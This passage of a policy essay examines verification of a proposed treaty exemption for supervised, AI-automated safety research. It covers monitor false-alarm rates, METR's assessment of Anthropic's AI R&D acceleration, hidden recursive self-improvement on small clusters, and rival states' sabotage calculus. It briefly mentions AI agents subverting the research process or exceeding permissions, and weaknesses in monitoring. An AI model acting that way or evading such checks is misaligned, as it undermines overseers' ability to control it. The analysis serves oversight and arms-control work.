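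A developer could also exploit the exemption by crediting a human team with a method that an autonomous laboratory had discovered, since supervised capabilities research would remain legal and would produce new methods too. Inspectors would have to trace the method's history through the developer's records. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code, which would make it harder to rewrite that history later.

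Capability tests are the least useful of the six for checking an exempted project. During a halt, any large improvement would suggest a violation, but where capabilities research continues, an improvement could have many innocent explanations. A surprising score is then only a reason to look further.

### How many reviewers it takes

Automated monitoring still creates work for people. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. If each of those 300 false alarms takes two hours to review, the developer needs 600 hours of review a day, or 75 full-time reviewers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the developer would need seven or eight reviewers.

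Flagging only the clearest cases would lower the rate, but the monitor would then miss more real breaches. Real breaches may also be rare. If three of the 30,000 sessions broke the rules and the monitor caught all three, about one flag in a hundred would be genuine at the 1% rate. A reviewer who handled four flags a day would see a genuine one about every five weeks, and might well stop expecting to find any.

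Developers will want to use AI for the first round of reviews, as METR's investigators had to after the Hugging Face incident. This reduces the hours people spend reviewing but brings back the problem of who checks the AI. A partial answer is to plant known breaches among the sessions and count how many the reviewers find.

### Indicators of research automation

Reviewing individual sessions does not show whether a developer as a whole is losing track of its agents' work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call this problem the oversight gap, meaning the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to review, reducing the number of people who could review it, or causing those people to lose their detailed knowledge of the code. It can also narrow the gap if it frees researchers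 from routine work and they spend that time on checking.

They propose 14 metrics and recommend that companies start with those that are easiest to collect. Several would help an inspector judge whether the human decisions in an exemption are real:

- **Use of AI in high-stakes decisions.** A rise could mean that people are giving up the choice of problems or the approval of results.
- **How researchers spend their time.** If the agents' output doubles and the hours spent on review do not, people are probably checking less of it.
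- **Lists of what AI systems have permission to do.** An inspector can compare these with the terms of the registered project.
- **Incidents in which AI subverts the research process.** Collecting these takes somewhat more effort.
- **Retrospective studies of how well oversight worked.** These take the most effort, but they are the only item here that directly tests whether human review catches defects.

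Other metrics measure the extent of automation: the number of researchers, the division of computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. Outsiders can estimate the first two from public sources, so a rival could track them without any agreement, though it would learn nothing about a particular project from them.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that no single metric perfectly tracks automation or its effects. They would be particularly concerned if AI were making more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for commercially sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Such totals would help a government understand the pace of automation, but a rival checking whether one developer is keeping its promises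 would need that developer's own figures.

### Research on a few chips

All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the research takes place. Scher cites 2025 research by Barnett estimating that about half of the innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s. That corresponds to around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s at full speed could do in about 35 hours. Scher says a cluster of eight is more than an ordinary consumer owns but small enough to be "effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

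Safety experiments can be just as small. Eight GPUs could do all the training for the roughly 1,600 methods in the main part of Anthropic's August study in a little over four days. This excludes the chips that ran Claude, which would have been in a large datacentre, but an inspector could detect little of the work from the training alone.

People in the industry report, however, that many ideas work in small tests and fail in large ones. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A developer that wants to rely on a discovery therefore needs to test it on more chips, where inspectors have a better chance of noticing. Undeclared work on a few chips could produce a list of promising ideas, but probably not a new frontier model.

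For now, hidden research also needs people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development, and that many fewer can advance the frontier. Inspectors can interview these people, and any of them might report a secret project. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find such projects. He suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and paying informants as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

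Once AI can do the research alone, "only compute is needed". A hidden project would then consist of chips and a copy of a capable model, which a leading developer already has. An AI researcher is easy to copy, and small models can run on consumer hardware. Few people would know about the project, so few could report it.

Automation also has advantages for inspectors. Scher points out that reading everything an AI does raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think AI agents' work can be easier to audit than a human researcher's because the agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning. But inspectors get these advantages only if they have access to the chips, which a hidden project would not give them.

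These points favour an exemption that requires human decisions rather than one that allows fully autonomous work. In each registered project, identified people would choose the problem and approve the results, and inspectors could question them separately. An autonomous laboratory would have few or no people to question.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on what outsiders can learn from inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI; it was not checking an exemption.

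METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, and reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw, which included:

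- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- the history of improvements in training methods and efficiency
- computing power used for training, and spending over time on running AI agents
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with important staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

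Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive. Two of its researchers met METR's team frequently and collected and analysed data for the team. That helped METR understand the data, but it also meant the company under examination did part of the analysis.

### How METR arrived at "around twice the rate"

METR started with a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine the results of many tests into one score. It compared how fast the score for Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

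acceleration = growth rate since October 2025 / growth rate before October 2025

METR's result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means that a score that had been rising by 10 points a year would now be rising by 19. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Someone who could test only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

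METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The most dramatic figure came from informal polls on Anthropic's workplace chat, in which staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and because individual speed is not the same as the company's speed. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in a review published in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion,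 partly because of a staff survey's sample size and framing.

The final estimate of "around twice" is the judgement of most of the METR staff on the project, who disagreed significantly among themselves. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, reports that different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4.

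METR also lists reasons its estimate may be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, or Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated growth in models' practical effects.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

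Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said an exact account of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for other developers. The concern about giving others a roadmap would apply equally to an inspector's report on successful automated safety research, because the methods can also advance capabilities.

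Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the sceptics included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some complained of a lack of rigour, due largely to the redactions, while others thought that Anthropic's progress was driven by spending on computing power that was growing even faster. Ball adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power that runs finished models. AI agents use that computing power to write code, design experiments and analyse results, and every frontier developer has expanded it enormously.

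thezvi criticises METR from the other side, arguing that the acceleration should have surprised nobody. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as the price of getting the report, and he supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version.

METR's access let it compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In the private version, Anthropic considered this estimate more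 likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The difference mattered because a doubling of the pace is one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with the same data, a developer and an inspector can disagree about whether a threshold based on speed has been reached.

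### From METR's assessment to an inspection

An inspector checking the sample clause would have a simpler question to answer than METR's. The inspector would check whether a named reviewer approved a dataset before a research model used it. The yes-or-no answer should be in the records, and the inspector could publish it without revealing how the dataset works, so redactions would matter less.

But the inspector would need stronger rights than METR had. METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, on a scope agreed beforehand, and could not insist on seeing what the company withheld. Under those conditions, an inspector could check the projects a developer chose to show but could not look for the ones it left out. An agreement would have to guarantee access to the register, the approval records and the code for large training runs, and specify what happens if a developer refuses.

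It would also need many more people. METR's assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's time for one question at one company. The 75 reviewers in the earlier example would together work that many hours in less than two days.

METR reports that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If that is right, Anthropic had not crossed the red line by October. But METR presents this as something Anthropic's staff told it. METR's team had at least seen internal documents on autonomous research. A foreign government has not, so it would be relying on what the staff told an evaluator that Anthropic had invited.

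## Whether a rival state would accept the exemption

A rival state that mainly fears AI escaping human control has good reason to accept an exemption for supervised safety research, but one that mainly fears domination has much less. Even a sincere project that passes every inspection could help the other side build AI that is safe enough to use for domination. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither appears to have raised automated research.

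### Loss of control and domination

MAIM rests on the fear that a rival will either lose control of its superintelligence or keep control of it and dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja treat both possibilities as grounds for sabotage, but alignment research affects them differently.

A state that builds superintelligence would itself suffer if it lost control of it, which gives the state a reason to hold back. Successful alignment research weakens that reason by making loss of control less likely, and it also gives the state an AI that follows instructions.

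Alignment research can leave a rival worse off if it makes the other state more likely to build superintelligence. As an invented example, suppose the rival assigns a loss of 100 to the other state losing control of its superintelligence, and a loss of 80 to being dominated by that state if it keeps control. The rival thinks the other state is 20% likely to build superintelligence and would then have a 50% chance of losing control, so the rival's expected loss is 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80) = 18. Alignment research then cuts the chance of losing control to 10%, but the other state becomes more confident and is now 30% likely to go ahead. The rival's expected loss rises to 0.3 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80) = 24.6. If the rival assigned domination a loss of only 30, the same research would lower its expected loss from 13 to 11.1.

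Allies should be the easiest to persuade. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would be gravely concerned about a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too, and alignment research reduces that threat. Their opposite example is Russia, which American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure. States with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' models. An exemption agreed between the United States and China would not bind Russia.

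How much a state fears domination also depends on the gap in capabilities. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would pull far ahead. They say China is only about six months behind and could probably steal an American model. A commenter on their essay, defending MAIM, replies that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability once progress accelerates. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current rate. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that an intelligence explosion could make a modest military lead decisive and tempt rivals to act first.

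Recent public statements reflect both a fear of losing control of AI and a fear of the rival state. Xi told Trump in November that their countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an October commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complained that the United States treats China's progress as a threat to be eliminated. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this evidence, neither government would judge an exemption by its effect on control alone.

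### Ways to reassure a rival

Sharing alignment results would help both states control their own AI, and would prevent either from being the only one able to build superintelligence with confidence. But it would not close a gap in chips or models, and if both states trusted their alignment methods, they might race harder.

Tests are easier to share than training methods. The Global Times commentary suggests starting with incident reporting and with tests for whether AI agents exceed their permissions. Such tests reveal faults but do little to make a model more capable. A training method is more likely to improve capabilities as well, so a government that wants to keep its lead would be reluctant to share one.

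Joint work would reassure a rival more, but it would conflict with current American policy. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas datacentres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A joint laboratory working on frontier models would have to give Chinese researchers some of the access these rules are meant to deny them. Joint work would be easier to start with small open models, like those in Anthropic's August experiments.

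Limits on capability that apply whatever a project's purpose address domination most directly. If neither state may build a model above an agreed level, neither gains permission to build a stronger one by calling the project safety research. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would impose a limit of this kind, and Chan and colleagues' cap on the pace of progress is a milder one. Under either limit, better alignment would make the permitted models safer but would not make a much stronger model lawful.

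The two governments would probably want different limits. A common ceiling would let China catch up with the United States. A cap on the rate of progress would preserve the American lead, and the Global Times commentary warns that arms-control language could be used to "entrench existing technological disparities". A compromise might let the trailing state progress faster until it reaches a common ceiling, though Bessent's remarks suggest that Washington would resist it.

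A rival state would therefore most readily accept an exemption without a capability limit for work that does little to increase power, such as monitoring, red-teaming and studies of existing models. It would have more reason to object to alignment training for the next frontier model, even with the human checks in the sample clause.

### An illustrative decision

A simple calculation shows how good inspections would have to be. Let p be the chance that the other side is running a hidden recursion, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of sabotage. A state sabotages the project if

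p × L > C

With a loss of 100 and a cost of 5, it acts when its suspicion is above 5%.

Suppose the rival state initially puts the chance of a hidden recursion at 20%, which is high enough that it would act without more information. Inspectors then investigate, catching 90% of hidden recursions and wrongly flagging 10% of honest developers. In 1,000 such cases, 200 would involve a hidden recursion and 800 would not. The inspectors would clear 20 of the 200 and 720 of the 800. Only 20 of the 740 cleared cases, or about 2.7%, would involve a recursion, so the state would not act after a clean report.

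If the inspectors caught only 60% of hidden recursions, they would clear 80 of the 200. The state would then put the chance that a cleared project was hiding recursion at 80 out of 800, or 10%, and it would attack despite the clean report.

The general formula, with d for the share of recursions that inspectors catch and f for the share of honest developers they wrongly accuse, is

suspicion after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

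| Share of recursions caught | What inspectors report | Suspicion afterwards | Does the state act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Nothing wrong | 2.7% | No |
| 60% | Nothing wrong | 10% | Yes |
| 60% | Nothing wrong, in two independent inspections | 4.7% | No |
| 90% | A violation | 69% | Yes |
| 90% | A violation, then nothing wrong in an independent second inspection | 20% | Yes |

If a rival state initially sees a 20% chance that recursion is being hidden, inspectors have to catch about 81% of hidden recursions for one clean report to reassure it, and about 95% if it initially sees a 50% chance. An exemption is therefore easier to negotiate before relations deteriorate.

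The share of breaches that inspectors catch has to be calculated from all recursions, including those at undeclared sites. Inspectors might find nearly every breach in the registered projects and still miss a secret laboratory. A second inspection would not help much if it missed the same site, because the two results would not be independent.

An honest developer has a one in ten chance of triggering a false alarm, and one clean inspection afterwards only brings the rival's suspicion back down to 20%. The agreement therefore needs a step between an alarm and an attack, such as the pause in the sample clause, to give time for more inspections.

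The calculation leaves out several things that could change the decision:

- **Retaliation.** Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the risk of retaliation raises the cost of sabotage from 5 to 30, the threshold rises to 30%. A state with a 20% suspicion would then leave the project alone even without an inspection.
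- **Sabotage that only delays.** If an attack would avert just half the loss, because the developer could rebuild, the threshold doubles to 10%.
- **Domination through permitted work.** Suppose the rival also sees a 4% chance that lawful research will give the other side a decisive lead, at the same loss of 100. After the better inspection, the combined risk is about 6.6%, which is above the threshold. Inspectors cannot lower the 4%, because there is no violation to find.

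A state might not calculate this way, and nobody knows the real values. But the example shows that better inspections can solve the problem of cheating without solving the problem of domination.

### Poor visibility and mistaken attacks

Critics of MAIM doubt that rivals could judge each other's projects accurately. Jason Ross Arnold, in his AI Frontiers essay on observability, gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Analysts who watch chips and datacentres could also underestimate a rival by missing a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors.

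A rival state could easily mistake an automated safety programme for prohibited AI research. The programme might buy thousands of chips to run agents that monitor other agents, and from outside these would look like agents doing AI research. Registering the programme in advance would give the rival another explanation to check. It would do little to help the rival detect a better algorithm, which a developer could find outside the programme.

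Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it seems close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to attack first. Inspections could slow the spiral only if they were already under way, because a government that believed a breakthrough was days away would not wait for inspectors to arrive. He adds that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its methods. A developer would also worry that foreign inspectors might steal its methods.

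David Abecassis makes a related criticism in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is expected to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because a state cannot enforce a red line without monitoring it, and it cannot monitor it without inspections. The exemption partly avoids this problem by offering a developer protection in return for access, though this would let the rival see only the registered projects.

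Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, warns of "salami slicing", in which a developer approaches the line in steps too small to justify a response. The sample clause would make one step easier to see, because named reviewers would have to approve results before a new model does research. But developers could widen the exemption gradually by registering broader problems and more agents each year. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on limits that developers cannot raise on their own.

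A harder problem is what Abecassis calls the short "breakout" distance between acceptable use and a decisive advantage. A laboratory with thousands of agents running safety experiments already has the chips, models and software for capabilities research. To switch, its managers might only need to change the agents' instructions and the tests used to score them. A rival state would therefore have reason to insist on small projects, even if it believed everything in the register.

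Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because halting its own programme would leave it about as badly off as being attacked, since it loses the programme either way. An exemption could strengthen deterrence, because a state that stayed within the terms would keep its safety research and the benefits of safer products, and would lose both if it broke them.

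Two of the three have since worked on alternatives to threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and want to avoid disrupting American progress. If resilience helped a state withstand a rival's lead, the state could accept an exemption more easily. In the sabotage example, lowering the loss from 100 to 40 would raise the threshold to 12.5%, so even the weaker inspection would prevent an attack.

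### Whether assisted research is a "less risky" method

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would fear each other's projects even if nobody had proposed a deterrence policy. They also defend a vague red line by comparing it to laws that use words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

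The legal comparison has a weakness because rival states have no equivalent of the courts, which decide what "reasonable" means and publish their decisions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to clarify the red line and say that, in the worst case, early acts of sabotage would show that someone had crossed it. In that case, a safety team would learn that its experiment had crossed the line only after a rival sabotaged it.

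Their more useful reply is that threats can influence how a state develops AI even if they do not stop it. If rivals threaten to sabotage projects that use especially risky methods, such as a recursion, a state has a reason to choose "less risky methods". AI-assisted safety research looks like one of these, since human direction and checking reduce the risk of losing control.

The argument therefore supports a promise not to attack supervised alignment research. A threat can steer developers towards a safer method only if they know which methods will not be attacked. A written exemption could protect the supervised work, while the red line stayed vague for projects with little human oversight, where uncertainty might discourage developers from going further.

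Assisted research is less risky than a recursion mainly because it lowers the chance of losing control of AI. METR attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI that assists people, so a state could gain a large lead without a recursion. A rival worried about domination could reasonably object that assisted research leads to the same result more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja do not say whether they would accept an exemption for it.

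### What sabotage and secrecy would do to safety research

Covert sabotage could be worse for safety research than an open attack. Abecassis points out that developers usually notice when a training run goes wrong and can return to an earlier copy of the model. A slightly altered safety test is harder to notice. If an intruder corrupted the data behind an evaluation, the developer might trust a dangerous model or spend months investigating a fault that did not exist. Researchers who found signs of tampering would also have to work out whether a foreign agency or their own AI was responsible.

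Theft is another risk. The comment defending MAIM counts stealing model weights as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. But the thief might not get the monitoring systems and trained staff that make the model safer to use. Theft could therefore make domination less likely but loss of control more likely.

Hiding AI progress to avoid sabotage would also do damage. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, threatens massive retaliation and makes its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Arnold thinks states might also spread false information to make their AI seem less advanced.

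A developer following such a strategy would probably publish less alignment research and admit fewer outside evaluators. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and Anthropic's reports on its automated researchers would be much harder to repeat. Other developers would have fewer chances to find mistakes in the research or use its results.

Some protective measures, such as cutting a laboratory off from outside networks, serve both safety and secrecy. If a rival hardened its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of belligerent intentions. A developer that isolates its laboratory to contain dangerous agents could therefore alarm the state it is trying to reassure. An exemption should explicitly allow isolation for safety, provided inspectors can enter.

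### The US–China dialogue

The dialogue announced in September 2026 is the most obvious place to negotiate an exemption, but neither government has publicly named automated research as an agenda item. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the September summit. In its account, the American government announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government said that the countries can continue their dialogue, should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and must keep AI under human control.

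Neither arrangement comes with enforcement or verification, so War on the Rocks describes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding) rather than arms control. An exemption that depends on inspectors would go well beyond them.

Bessent's agenda for the dialogue includes human judgment and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such testing would miss much automated research, because developers use their newest models internally first.

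Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, and the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs notes, but no published text explains what these would be. At the same summit Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

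As of late November, no published commitment covered AI systems that do AI research, whether for safety or for capabilities. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade is expected to take up much of the discussion.

China may soon need an exemption as much as the United States does. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Any promise would have to be mutual, so American officials should ask whether they would leave a Chinese laboratory alone on the terms they want for Anthropic or OpenAI.

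Negotiators could start with the agenda item on human judgment, asking each side to explain which decisions in AI research people must make and comparing the answers with the sample clause. The two governments could later use the incident channel to send notices of registered safety projects and of any breach. Both steps would show whether the governments mean the same thing by human control, and neither would require inspectors. They would not justify a promise not to sabotage.
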